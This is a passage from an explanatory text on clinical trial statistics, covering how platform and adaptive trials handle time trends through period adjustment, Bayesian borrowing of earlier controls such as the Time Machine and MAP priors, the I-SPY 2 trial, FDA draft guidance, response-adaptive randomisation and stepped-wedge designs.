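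Bofill Roig and colleagues used a smaller trial, with 125 people on control and 125 on A in each period, and 250 on B. Period adjustment kept the false positive rate at 2.5% when trends were equal across arms, whether the change was gradual, sudden or reversed partway through. It also lowered the variance of the control estimate by 25%. For a true effect of 0.25 standard deviations, these settings imply a power of about 63% with concurrent controls only and 71% with adjusted reuse. Pooling without adjustment would give 80%, but only if there were no trend to bias the result.

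The false positive rate could exceed 5% when the control group improved more over time than group A. When group A improved more, the rate could fall below 1%, and the test lost power. Results were worst in trials with a yes-or-no outcome where A was harmful, with false positive rates that could exceed 10%.

Period adjustment can be more useful when a trial has more interventions, provided that they overlap. In *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials*, Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2024) simulated a platform trial with ten interventions of 250 people each and tested the fifth. Period adjustment controlled the false positive rate at every strength of trend they tried. It gave no extra power when all the interventions entered together, because there were no earlier controls, or when each entered only as the last one finished, because no interventions overlapped.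 Power was highest when a new intervention entered after every 175 patients.

More flexible models did not solve the problem. Smooth curves handled gradual trends but produced too many false positives when outcomes changed abruptly. Krotka and colleagues also tried treating the period effects as random draws from a common distribution, which pulls them towards zero. This increased power when there was no trend but did not control the false positive rate when there was one.

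Having many interventions can also reduce the effect of unequal trends. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with ten interventions, where the trends for the first nine varied randomly around the control group's. The differences averaged out, and the false positive rate for the tenth stayed at its intended level. In a trial with three interventions, however, the rate was further from its intended level when the first two shared the same deviation from the control trend than when only one deviated. Averaging therefore helps little if a change in care makes all the active interventions deviate from the control trend in the same way, as it would if it reached only the control arm.

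### How an interim analysis can bias a later comparison

Platform trials often drop an intervention early because it is clearly working or clearly failing. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig, 2025) found that this can bias the estimate for a later intervention even when there is no time trend.

Reusing earlier controls can bias the estimate of intervention B's effect if investigators review intervention A when B joins the trial. If A stops, nobody receives it in period 2, so the model cannot estimate the trend and uses only the current controls. If A continues, the model also uses the earlier controls. But A is more likely to continue after a review for lack of benefit if the earlier controls happened to do badly. On average, the earlier controls that enter the analysis therefore make the control condition look worse than it is,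 and B look better.

Stopping A for clear success has the opposite effect. A is more likely to stop if the earlier controls did badly, so those who remain in the analysis did slightly too well on average, and B looks worse. The average bias over all trials, whether A stops or continues, is

bias = ρ × σ × √(1/n_A1 + 1/n_C1) × [φ(c_F − δ) − φ(c_E − δ)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. A stops for lack of benefit if its test statistic is below c_F and for success if it is above c_E. δ is A's true effect divided by its standard error at the review. B's own effect does not appear in the formula, and neither does the time trend.

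Suppose each arm has 150 people per period, A has no effect, and A stops only if it is doing worse than the controls. A then has an even chance of continuing, and when it continues, B's estimated effect is too high by about 0.023 standard deviations. That is only 7% of the effect that Krotka and colleagues' simulated trials were designed to detect (0.32 standard deviations), but it raises the false positive rate from 2.5% to nearly 4%. The average bias is greatest when A has about an even chance of continuing and the two periods are the same size.

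The proposed correction estimates the bias and subtracts it whenever A continues. This requires an estimate of A's true effect, and A's early results are a poor basis for one because they determined whether A continued. Estimates based on those results left some of the bias in place. The best version used data from both periods and adjusted for A having passed the review. In simulations with 100,000 runs per scenario, it kept the false positive rate at 2.5%, within simulation error, under gradual, sudden, seasonal and randomly wandering trends.

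The correction still gave more power than concurrent controls alone, but the gain was notably smaller than in a trial without a review. It also still assumes equal trends. Krotka and colleagues tested the correction with two interventions and a review of A just as B entered, the timing that causes the most bias. With several interventions and reviews, there may be no simple formula for the bias, and analysts may have to estimate it by simulation.

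A successful intervention can become the new control, as dexamethasone did in RECOVERY. Investigators then have to decide whether to keep the data from before the change. Krotka and colleagues cite work showing that this choice can substantially alter the false positive rate and power of later comparisons.

### When the gain is worth the assumption

The argument for using only concurrent controls is that randomisation protects the comparison whatever happens to usual care, so nobody has to defend an assumption about trends. This matters most in a trial that will decide whether patients get a treatment. Lee and Wason recommend calculating the sample size for such trials as if only concurrent controls will be available.

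Regulators have been cautious too. Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues reviewed 37 European and American guidelines available in May 2021. Thirty raised concerns that earlier or outside controls might not be comparable, and 12 accepted them for rare diseases. Only four were about platform trials, and most of the concerns were about controls from outside the trial, which are usually harder to compare than earlier patients in the same trial.

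Adjusted reuse can be worthwhile when the gain in precision outweighs the bias it adds. By the formulas above, it reduces the mean squared error (the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth) if the change in A's true effect is smaller than the standard error of the trial's estimate of that change. In the example, this limit is about 7 percentage points. With ten times as many people, it would be about 2 points, so larger changes in A's effect are acceptable in smaller trials.

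The trial's own data are little help in deciding whether the change is below the limit. A test at the 5% level would detect a change equal to the limit only about 17% of the time, so investigators have to rely mostly on what they know about the disease, the interventions and recent changes in care. A lower mean squared error doesn't guarantee an acceptable false positive rate. At the 7-point limit, if A's effect had changed in the direction that favours B, the false positive rate would be about 6.5% instead of 2.5%. That might be acceptable in an early trial that selects drugs for further testing, but it would be hard to justify in the final trial before approval.

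Reusing earlier control data, with adjustment for changes over time, is easiest to defend when patients are scarce, the trial is short, the outcome is objective and usual care has been stable for years. At least one other intervention must also have been tested in both periods, with enough participants to estimate the trend. If a new treatment has reached only the control arm, or is likely to change how well that other intervention works, investigators should use only concurrent controls.

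Most of the methods that Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues reviewed instead give earlier controls less weight, often through Bayesian models that depend on how similar the periods appear to be. Investigators should commit to a method before they see the control results, since otherwise they could reuse earlier controls only when doing so favours the new intervention. Bofill Roig and colleagues also recommend reporting the concurrent-only result alongside any analysis that reuses earlier controls. If only the adjusted analysis finds a benefit, readers will know that the finding depends on the assumption of equal trends.

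## How do hierarchical models decide how much weight earlier data get?

A hierarchical model lets analysts use earlier controls without pooling them fully. It treats the control risks in different periods as related but not identical, and estimates how much they differ. The more they differ, the less weight the earlier data get. Most of these models are Bayesian, which means analysts start with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, and update it with the trial's data to get a posterior distribution. The weight depends mainly on how much risk typically changes between periods, which a trial with few periods can't estimate well.

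### The calculation with two periods

In the earlier pooling example, 200 earlier controls had a 30% risk of harm and 100 current controls had a 20% risk. The simplest hierarchical model for these data is

current control log-odds = earlier control log-odds + random change

where the random change has an average of zero and a standard deviation of τ (tau). If τ is 0, the risk cannot change. If τ is 0.5, a typical change multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.65, which would take a risk of 30% to 41% or 21%.

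The observed log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 for the earlier controls and ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 for the current ones. The sampling variance of each is 1/[n × risk × (1 − risk)], which gives 1/42 = 0.0238 and 1/16 = 0.0625. Because the risk may have changed since the earlier controls enrolled, the model adds τ² to their variance when it uses them to estimate the current risk.

Precision is 1 divided by the variance. The precision of the posterior is the sum of the prior's precision and the data's, as Sokolova, Sokolov and Polson (2026), in *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials*, explain. The earlier controls act as the prior here, so their weight is their share of the total:

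weight of earlier data = [1/(0.0238 + τ²)] / [1/(0.0238 + τ²) + 1/0.0625]

With τ = 0, the earlier data get a weight of 42/(42 + 16), or 72%. The combined log-odds are 0.72 × (−0.847) + 0.28 × (−1.386) = −0.996, which corresponds to a risk of 27.0%. With τ = 0.5, the precision of the earlier data falls from 42 to 3.65, so their weight falls to 3.65/(3.65 + 16), or 19%. The combined log-odds are then −1.286, which corresponds to a risk of 21.7%.

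The last column of the table shows how often intervention B from the same example, which has no effect, would appear to have a significant benefit. The intended rate is 2.5%.

| τ | Typical range for current risk, starting from 30% | Weight of earlier data | Estimated control risk | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 72% | 27.0% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 28% to 32% | 65% | 26.2% | 22% |
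| 0.2 | 26% to 34% | 49% | 24.6% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 21% to 41% | 19% | 21.7% | 4% |
| 1 | 14% to 54% | 6% | 20.5% | 3% |

When τ is large enough to keep false positives near the intended rate, borrowing earlier data adds little precision. At τ = 0.5, the 200 earlier controls add as much precision as about 23 extra current controls. An unlimited number of earlier controls would add only as much as 25, because even if the analysts knew the old risk exactly, they would still be uncertain how much it had changed.

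### Where τ comes from

Two periods provide only one observed change from which to estimate τ. The fall from 30% to 20% is most likely under a τ of about 0.45, but only 1.8 times as likely as under τ = 0 and 1.3 times as likely as under τ = 1. The earlier data get a weight of 72% if τ = 0 and 6% if τ = 1, so their weight depends largely on the prior for τ.

One common choice is a half-normal prior, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its scale sets how large a change the analysts consider plausible. The same data give these results under three different scales:

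| Scale of the prior for τ | Average weight of earlier data | Estimated control risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 26.2% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23.0% |
| 2 | 15% | 21.4% |

An intervention with a 20% risk would appear to prevent about 6 cases per 100 people under the first prior and between 1 and 2 under the last. The middle scale is the default in *NCC* (Krotka, Hees and colleagues, 2023), a software package for analysing platform trials. Using a default makes the choice of prior less arbitrary, but nobody has checked this one against how fast care is changing in a particular disease.

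### The Bayesian Time Machine

*The Bayesian Time Machine* (Saville, Berry and colleagues, 2022) extended this approach to many periods and to every arm of a platform trial. The name comes from sports research. In the 1990s, Scott Berry and colleagues compared athletes from different eras through players whose careers overlapped, according to Berry Consultants' *The role of the time machine in adaptive platform trials*. Overlapping treatments link the periods of a platform trial in the same way.

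Analysts divide the trial into equal intervals, numbered backwards from the most recent, and model each person's outcome as

log-odds = starting level + effect of treatment + effect of patient characteristics + α_t

where α_t is the effect of interval t. The most recent interval is the reference, so α₁ = 0. The others follow a smoothing model:

α₂ ~ N(0, τ²)

α_t ~ N(2α_{t−1} − α_{t−2}, τ²) for t = 3 and above

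N(m, τ²) means a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation τ. The average in the last line continues the straight line through the two neighbouring intervals. For example, if the log-odds changed by 0.1 between one pair of intervals, the expected change between the next pair is also 0.1. In this second-order model, τ mostly measures how sharply a trend bends, so a steady trend can continue for years even if τ is small. In a first-order model, such as the one in *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients*, each interval is expected to resemble its neighbour, as in the two-period example.

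Saville and colleagues put the prior on 1/τ², using a gamma distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.01. The distribution's mean of 10 corresponds to a τ of about 0.32, and the prior carries only as much information as a fifth of one interval's data. It is also very wide, with half its probability on values of τ above about 4, which would mean typical 60-fold changes in the odds. In the two-period example, this prior gives the earlier controls about 26% of the weight.

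Bofill Roig and colleagues advise against an uninformative prior for τ when there may be few intervals. They suggest that investigators state the change they expect between intervals and a larger change they consider very unlikely, then find a gamma distribution that fits both. If investigators expect a τ of 0.1 and allow only a 1% chance that it exceeds 0.5, the gamma parameters are about 1.5 and 0.015. At a risk of 30%, τ values of 0.1 and 0.5 correspond to typical changes of about 2 and 10 percentage points.

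### What the Time Machine gained in simulations

Saville (2023) describes the simulations in *The Bayesian Time Machine*, a talk with the same title as the paper. Each trial had ten intervals of 100 patients, with five treatments entering at different times. The response rate on control began at 50% and then stayed constant, rose steadily, or rose and fell. Treatments either had no effect or doubled the odds of response.

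The results are for the fifth treatment, which enrolled patients only in the last four intervals. In one version of the trial, it had 68 patients, 68 concurrent controls and 198 earlier controls. In another version, which dropped older treatments as it added new ones, the numbers were 111, 111 and 208. Saville and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials per scenario.

| Analysis | Bias | Mean squared error compared with the Time Machine |
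|---|---|---|
| Concurrent controls only | None | Higher in every scenario |
| Pool all controls | Substantial when rates drifted | Lower with no drift or a rise and fall, more than twice as high with a steady rise |
| Adjust for each interval separately | Small in some scenarios | Higher in every scenario |
| Time Machine | Small in some scenarios | – |

Saville and colleagues estimate that the model improves both power and mean squared error by about 20% over concurrent controls, but acknowledge that it risks a small bias and slightly more false positives than intended.

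These results are good evidence that smoothing helps when change is gradual. None of the additional scenarios tested a sudden jump; they were a lopsided rise and fall, a steady decline and a rise that levelled off. Every analysis also assumed constant treatment effects. Saville works for Berry Consultants, which designs trials of this kind, so an independent comparison under less favourable conditions would be useful.

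The choice of model can matter little in a single trial. When Krotka and colleagues analysed one hypothetical dataset with three methods, the estimated odds ratio was 2.69 with ordinary period adjustment (95% interval 1.20 to 6.51), 2.60 with the Time Machine (1.15 to 6.10) and 2.74 with a meta-analytic-predictive prior (1.19 to 6.18). All three methods led to the conclusion that the treatment worked. One dataset isn't enough to tell which method would be wrong more often.

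### Other ways to discount earlier controls

The meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior treats the control log-odds in each period as a random draw around a common average. Analysts estimate the average and spread from earlier periods, predict the control risk in the current period, and use that prediction as the prior for the current controls.

A MAP prior doesn't depend on the order of the periods. Equally large control groups with risks of 40%, 30% and 20% produce the same prediction whether risk rose or fell over time, whereas the Time Machine uses the direction of the trend. A MAP prior also doesn't use data from the other treatment arms, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that they share the control group's trend, but it also can't use their data to correct for one.

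The robust version mixes the MAP prior with a vague one that allows almost any risk. The vague part might start with 10% of the probability, the default in Krotka and colleagues' software. If the current controls differ greatly from the prediction, Bayesian updating moves most of the probability to the vague part, and the earlier data lose most of their influence.

A power prior discounts the earlier data directly. Analysts raise the likelihood of those data to a power between 0 and 1, which for a yes-or-no outcome means counting each earlier person as a fraction of a person. At a power of 0.5, the 200 earlier controls count as 100. Some versions estimate the power from the data, but with one earlier period this is as hard as estimating τ. A commensurate prior centres the current risk on the earlier one and estimates how closely they agree. With two periods, this is the model at the start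 of this section with τ estimated instead of fixed.

These methods differ most when the old and new data conflict. The table shows estimates of current control risk. In every case, 20% of the 100 current controls are harmed, while the risk among the 200 earlier controls varies.

| Method | Earlier risk 20% | Earlier risk 30% | Earlier risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power prior, power fixed at 0.5 | 20% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
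| Random change, τ fixed at 0.2 | 20% | 24.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, with a 10% vague component | 20% | 24.3% | 20.6% |
| Random change, τ estimated (half-normal prior, scale 0.5) | 20% | 23.0% | 22.5% |

(The vague component has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale.)

With a fixed discount, the earlier controls keep roughly the same weight however badly they fit, so a larger conflict causes a larger error. The vague component almost eliminates the error when the earlier risk was 50%, but hardly changes it when the earlier risk was 30%. Estimating τ reduces both errors but eliminates neither. Moderate changes are therefore the hardest to handle. In a trial of this size, a 10-point difference could be due to chance but is still large enough to cause a false positive.

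### Sudden changes and unequal trends

Usual care can change within weeks, as it did after the RECOVERY trial's dexamethasone result was announced. Smoothing spreads such a change over the neighbouring intervals, and a long stable period beforehand makes this worse by lowering the estimate of τ. If the estimate is 0.05, the two-period formula gives the earlier controls 70% of the weight, and the estimated control risk after a fall to 20% is 26.8%, almost as high as with full pooling. The fall would raise the estimate of τ, but one jump among many stable intervals might not raise it enough to correct the problem. If investigators know when care changed, they can add a step change to the model at that date or use only the controls who enrolled afterwards.

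No prior for τ can correct unequal trends between arms. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022), in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, point out that the Time Machine, like period adjustment, uses data from all arms to estimate the time trend. Both therefore correct too little when new care reaches only the control arm. With only two periods, smoothing would make the error larger than in the earlier example, because it also pulls the estimated trend towards zero.

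The Time Machine doesn't always make a comparison more precise. PRINCIPLE, a British trial of COVID-19 treatments for people outside hospital, planned to use it to compare inhaled budesonide with usual care. Recovery took a median of about 12 days with budesonide and 15 without. Saville reports that the earlier controls didn't help because there were too few patients and too little overlap between arms to estimate the drift. Because the drift was so uncertain, the model borrowed little from those controls, so the comparison gained no precision but wasn't biased by them.

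### Time-adjusted controls in I-SPY 2

I-SPY 2 is a phase 2 platform trial that tests drugs given before breast cancer surgery. Its main outcome is a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remains in the breast or lymph nodes at surgery. A drug "graduates" if its modeled chance of success in a hypothetical 300-patient phase 3 trial is at least 85%. Nine of 23 arms have graduated, according to Sokolova and colleagues.

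The investigators at first compared each drug only with concurrent controls. Clark, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*, explain why the method changed. In September 2013, the FDA approved a combination that included pertuzumab for tumours with high levels of the HER2 protein. The control treatment for these patients, paclitaxel and trastuzumab, did not include pertuzumab, so the investigators and the trial's safety board amended the trial in early 2014 to drop that control. The trial was then testing two new combinations containing pertuzumab, one of which had enrolled only 6 of its eventual 45 patients.

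To keep using the old controls, the investigators built an early version of the Time Machine with 90-day intervals. Controls from the most recent year get full weight, with no adjustment for time. For older controls, the model smooths drift separately for HER2-positive and HER2-negative patients. Its priors for drift have a standard deviation of only 0.03 in log-odds just beyond the first year, but allow drift to build up. For a patient randomised 750 days earlier, the priors imply a typical drift of roughly 0.2 in log-odds, or about 4 percentage points at a response rate of 25%.

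The control group had 31 patients, and the first had joined in March 2010, more than three years before the new combinations opened. The estimated response rate was 25% on the old treatment (95% interval 11% to 38%), compared with 55% on T-DM1 plus pertuzumab (41% to 69%) and 56% on paclitaxel, trastuzumab and pertuzumab (42% to 70%). Both combinations graduated. (The paper's abstract gives higher rates for all three: 33%, 63% and 72%.)

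Drift alone probably doesn't explain a 30-point gap, since the old treatment's response rate would have had to more than double. But 44% of the T-DM1 group had tumours in the highest-risk class of a genetic test called MammaPrint, compared with 16% of controls. The model adjusted for this difference, but 31 controls are few for such an adjustment. Clark and colleagues say that several other studies have supported the results, which is more reassuring than the model alone.

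Borrowing matters more when the observed difference is smaller. *Ganitumab and metformin plus standard neoadjuvant therapy in stage 2/3 breast cancer* (Yee, Isaacs and colleagues, 2021) reports on an I-SPY 2 arm that opened in July 2012, but whose 128 "contemporary" controls had been joining since March 2010. Among patients whose tumours were negative for both hormone receptors and HER2, the estimated response rates were 32% with the drugs and 21% without. Under the model, the drugs had a 91% probability of being better but only a 51% chance of success in a later trial, so they did not graduate from I-SPY 2.

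I-SPY 2 is a screening trial, so a phase 3 trial can still reveal that a drug graduated by mistake. But adjusting for time did not change the estimand, which was the benefit over a treatment that doctors were already abandoning. Patients choosing treatment in 2015 needed a comparison with care that included pertuzumab. To allow that comparison, the investigators made the successful pertuzumab combination the new control for HER2-positive patients.

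### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026, the FDA published *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a non-binding draft for drug developers marked "not for implementation". The FDA accepted public comments until 13 March, and Clinical Leader's *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026) still described the document as a draft on 5 June. In its announcement, the FDA listed non-concurrent controls among the sources that Bayesian analyses can use, and said the methods may be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients.

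Under the FDA's draft guidance, developers should construct priors systematically and transparently and justify them in the protocol, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials*. The protocol should also explain any borrowing, set the criteria for success, assess how much the prior influences the result, and report the design's operating characteristics, including its false positive rate and power.

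Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) reports that Sander Greenland, a statistician at the University of California, Los Angeles, worries that researchers could use priors to favour the result they want. The two-period example shows how easily this could happen, since the choice between defensible-looking priors changed the apparent benefit of a useless intervention from about 6 points to less than 2. Fixing the prior in advance does not fully prevent this, because researchers could choose a favourable one at the start. Reviewers can look for this if the protocol shows the false positive rate for several plausible changes in control risk, including a sudden one, and the final report gives results under several priors and from concurrent controls alone.

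## How can a trial or rollout be designed to cope with change while it runs?

Period adjustment and hierarchical models account for change after the data are collected. Investigators can also prepare for it before enrolment, by writing rules for altering the trial as results arrive or by randomising the order in which hospitals or regions start an intervention. Some of these designs protect a trial's power when baseline risk is lower than planned, and others produce an answer before care changes much. Response-adaptive randomisation, however, can make an ordinary time trend look like a benefit of the intervention.

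An adaptive design allows planned changes based on interim analysis of the trial's own data, according to FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the American release of a draft guideline from ICH, the council behind the estimands framework. This definition excludes unplanned amendments and changes based entirely on outside information, so it does not cover the I-SPY 2 investigators' decision to drop a control treatment because the FDA had approved pertuzumab. Trials need a separate written procedure for responding to outside developments, which in AI testing would include the release of a new public model. The procedure should specify who decides on the response and whether those people have seen the trial's results by arm.

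### Re-estimating the sample size

A trial loses power if fewer people come to harm than the investigators planned for. One remedy is to check the event rate partway through and recalculate the sample size. In the blinded version, statisticians look only at the overall rate across both arms, without knowing who is in which. With arms of equal size, they split that rate using the relative risk assumed at the start:

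control risk = 2 × overall risk / (1 + relative risk)

intervention risk = relative risk × control risk

They then put both risks into the usual sample-size formula. The earlier plan, for risks of 40% and 30%, needs 353 people per arm. If the first 353 of the 706 participants have an overall risk of 17.5% instead of the expected 35%, the assumed relative risk of 0.75 implies risks of 20% and 15%, and the trial needs 902 people per arm.

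The overall rate fits other explanations just as well:

| Assumed effect | Control risk | Intervention risk | Needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk of 0.75 | 20% | 15% | 902 |
| Reduction of 10 points | 22.5% | 12.5% | 223 |
| Relative risk of 0.4 | 25% | 10% | 97 |

Statisticians who re-estimate the sample size from blinded data don't know the true difference between the arms, so the protocol has to state which difference they will assume. Blinding also prevents anyone from extending the trial because they can see it is about to narrowly miss significance. The ICH's E20 draft, published by the FDA, recommends this use of blinded data, with the rule and the smallest and largest possible sample sizes fixed beforehand. Investigators can sometimes use ordinary tests afterwards, for example in a reasonably large two-arm trial that aims to show superiority on a continuous outcome.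 In a non-inferiority trial, however, even blinded re-estimation may raise the false positive rate.

The new sample size is only a rough guide. With 353 participants, the 95% interval for the overall risk runs from about 13.5% to 21.5%, so the trial could need anywhere from 700 to 1,220 people per arm. The check also uses data only from participants who have already joined. If the control risk falls again, to 15%, for everyone who enrols afterwards, 902 people per arm will give about 69% power instead of 80%. Investigators who expect the trend to continue can schedule more than one check.

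Some designs recalculate the sample size from the observed difference between the arms. This is riskier. ICH warns that ordinary analysis methods can then more than double the false positive rate. The usual safeguard is to analyse the participants from before and after the check separately, and combine the two results with weights chosen in advance:

Z = √w × Z₁ + √(1 − w) × Z₂

Z₁ and Z₂ are the test statistics from the two stages, and the fixed weight w might be the share of participants originally planned for the first stage. If the intervention has no effect, Z₂ follows the standard normal curve however many people the investigators decide to add, so the weighted combination Z does too. However, anyone who knows the new sample size and the rule for changing it can work out the interim effect, so ICH suggests rules with only a few possible sample sizes.

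### Waiting for a set number of events

When the outcome is the time until something happens, such as death or infection, power depends on the number of events. Investigators can therefore follow participants until a target number have occurred. For two equal arms, a two-sided 5% level and 80% power, the target is approximately

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln hazard ratio)²

where the hazard ratio compares the rates at which events occur in the two arms. A hazard ratio of 0.75 requires about 379 events, whatever the baseline risk.

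If a trial runs until it reaches a fixed number of events, a lower baseline risk makes it longer or larger but does not reduce its power. Suppose the target is 379 events, 2,000 people join at once, and the annual risk in the control group is 20%. The trial will reach its target in about 13 months. If the annual risk is 10%, it will take about 27 months, unless the investigators recruit 4,000 people instead.

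Usual care has more time to change in a longer trial, and reaching the target number of events does not preserve power if that change reduces the intervention's benefit over usual care. With a hazard ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.75, 379 events would give only about 35% power. Recruiting more people lets the trial reach its target sooner, but follow-up is then shorter, so the investigators learn less about lasting effects.

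Changing the target partway through creates a further problem, because people who are still well at the interim check will contribute events later. If investigators set the new target using other information about these people, such as early signs of illness, the false positive rate can rise even with fixed weights. The FDA's E20 draft offers several solutions, the simplest of which is to set a high target at the start and allow the trial to stop early.

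### Stopping early

A group-sequential trial can stop early at planned interim analyses, which reduces its exposure to change, but repeated testing requires stricter significance thresholds. If investigators test an ineffective intervention five times at equal intervals, using the 5% level each time, they will find at least one significant difference in about 14% of trials.

The table compares two common sets of thresholds, named after the statisticians who proposed them, for a trial with one interim analysis halfway through. Both keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. The chances of stopping are for the planned trial, with 353 people per arm and true risks of 40% and 30%.

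| Thresholds | Test statistic needed halfway | Needed at the end | Chance of stopping halfway | Extra participants for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming | 2.80 | 1.98 | 21% | Under 1% |
| Pocock | 2.18 | 2.18 | 42% | 11% |

Interim analyses don't always happen on schedule. Investigators can allow for this with an alpha-spending function, which sets how much of the 5% error rate they may use by the time any given share of the data is in. At each analysis, they calculate the significance threshold from the data they have.

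Trials that stop early tend to exaggerate the benefit. In the planned trial, the true reduction is 10 percentage points, but the observed reduction would have to be about 14 points to cross the O'Brien–Fleming threshold at the halfway point. Analysts can reduce this bias with adjusted estimates. Stopping early also leaves less information about safety, so ICH expects investigators to have enough participants and follow-up before the first interim analysis.

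An early result can also go out of date quickly. In the invented trial where a new standard of care arrived halfway through, the benefit fell from 10 points to 1. If that trial were analysed just before the change, using the O'Brien–Fleming threshold, it would have about an 81% chance of stopping with a positive result. The result would be correct for the old standard, but nobody would have tested the intervention with the new one.

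Trials can also stop for futility, when they are unlikely to show a benefit. ICH generally recommends non-binding futility rules, which let investigators continue for good reasons without raising the false positive rate. One such reason is that usual care is about to change, since a disappointing interim result may not predict how the intervention will perform after the change.

An independent monitoring committee normally reviews the results by arm and keeps them secret, because doctors who learn that a treatment looks weak may enrol different patients or give them other medicines. The interim analysis would then change who enrols and what care they receive, and analysts could not reliably adjust for this.

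### Adding and dropping arms

A long trial can stay relevant by adding promising interventions and dropping those no longer worth testing. The trial's rules should specify the possible changes, the data used to choose between them, and what happens to people already in an arm that closes.

Choosing the best arm from interim results introduces bias even when nothing changes over time. Suppose the true risk is 30% under each of two doses, and investigators continue the one that did better among the first 150 people per dose. The chosen dose's observed risk will be about 2 points too low on average. If another 150 people then receive that dose, the bias in the combined estimate will be about 1 point. Investigators therefore need a test that accounts for the selection, and preferably an adjusted estimate.

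Adding a new arm can also bias comparisons already under way. For example, a trial might start with 100 people on control and 100 on treatment A, both with a 30% risk. Risk then falls to 20%, and the investigators add treatment B and assign 100 more people to control but only 50 to A. A has no effect, but it looks slightly harmful because its overall risk is 26.7%, compared with 25% for control. If the investigators had kept assigning equal numbers to A and control, comparing their overall risks would have remained fair.

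Adding a treatment mid-trial has wider consequences when people are randomised more than once. Wang and colleagues discuss SNAP, a platform trial for bloodstream infections with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, in which patients who respond to their first treatment are randomised again after 7 or 14 days. In a simplified version with two first treatments and two later options, adding one first treatment increases the number of treatment strategies from four to six. People who joined before the addition could not have followed the two new strategies, so their data raise the same problems as data from non-concurrent controls.

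### How response-adaptive randomisation can mislead

Response-adaptive randomisation gives new participants a better chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better so far. Its appeal is ethical, since fewer people may receive the worse treatment. But it changes the allocation ratio over time, which removes the protection that a constant ratio gives against trends in risk or standard of care.

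Suppose an intervention has no effect. Risk is 30% in period 1, when the trial assigns 100 people to each arm. By luck, early results lead the algorithm to favour the intervention, and in period 2 it assigns 150 people to the intervention and 50 to control. Usual care has meanwhile reduced the risk to 20% in both arms. The expected results are:

| | Harmed on the intervention | Harmed on control | Apparent benefit |
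|---|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | None |
| Period 2 | 30 of 150 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | None |
| Pooled | 60 of 250 (24%) | 40 of 150 (26.7%) | 2.7 points |

The false benefit arises because 60% of the intervention group joined in the safer period, compared with a third of the control group. It disappears when analysts compare the arms within each period. With these allocations, pooling the periods would produce a significant benefit in about 8% of trials instead of the intended 2.5%, or in about 46% if every group were ten times as large. If risk had risen from 20% to 30%, the useless intervention would have appeared to raise risk by the same 2.7 points.

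In *Time Trends in Clinical Trials (related to 2023 ASA Biopharm panel)*, a post for the consultancy Berry Consultants, Viele (2023) recommends adjusting for period here too, with a new period whenever the allocation ratio changes. This usually loses little precision, even if there turns out to be no trend. As with earlier controls, the adjustment assumes that trends affect both arms equally. If the intervention's effect changes over time, Viele questions how any trial's average effect can justify giving the treatment years later.

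In the FDA's E20 draft, ICH asks investigators who propose response-adaptive randomisation to explain how they will deal with time trends, particularly in long trials and fast-changing epidemics. Investigators can change the allocation only once or a few times and combine the stages with fixed weights, as above. They can also use a re-randomisation test, in which analysts keep every participant's outcome and entry date fixed, rerun the allocation algorithm thousands of times, and count how often it produces a difference at least as large as the one observed. Any trend is present in every run, so it can't by itself create a significant result. ICH notes that a trial using this test may have less power than one with a fixed allocation ratio.

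Unequal groups also reduce precision. In period 2 of the example, assigning 150 of the 200 people to the intervention makes the variance of the comparison a third higher than an equal split would. If the intervention had reduced risk from 20% to 15%, the unequal split would have spared about 2.5 more people from harm. That might be worthwhile for a deadly disease with stable care, but when care is changing quickly, a fixed ratio with early stopping is usually safer.

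### Starting groups in random order

Sometimes an intervention will reach everyone eventually, but staff can't introduce it everywhere at once. In a stepped-wedge trial, all groups begin without the intervention and end with it, and chance decides the order in which they switch. The groups might be hospitals, wards or regions. The basic model is

outcome = overall level + effect of the group + effect of the period + θ × X + random error

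where X is 1 if the group has the intervention in that period and 0 if it does not, and θ is the intervention's effect. The group term allows for hospitals with persistently higher or lower risk, and the period term for trends that affect every hospital equally.

Here is a trial of a useless intervention while risk is falling everywhere. Bold type marks the periods in which a group has the intervention.

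| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30% | **26%** | **22%** | **18%** |
| Group 2 | 30% | 26% | **22%** | **18%** |
| Group 3 | 30% | 26% | 22% | **18%** |

A before-and-after comparison shows an 8-point benefit in every group. Group 1's risk, for example, falls from 30% before the intervention to an average of 22% afterwards. The three groups agree only because they share the same trend, so their agreement is not strong evidence of a benefit. The model also compares groups within the same period. In period 2, group 1 has the same risk as the two groups still waiting for the intervention, so the estimated effect is zero.

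The basic model assumes that the intervention reaches its full effect at once and keeps it. Staff often need time to learn a new procedure, so its effect may grow. For three equal groups in the pattern above, each with its own fixed level, the model's estimate is

θ = 1.2 × effect in the first period of use + 0.1 × effect in the second − 0.3 × effect in the third

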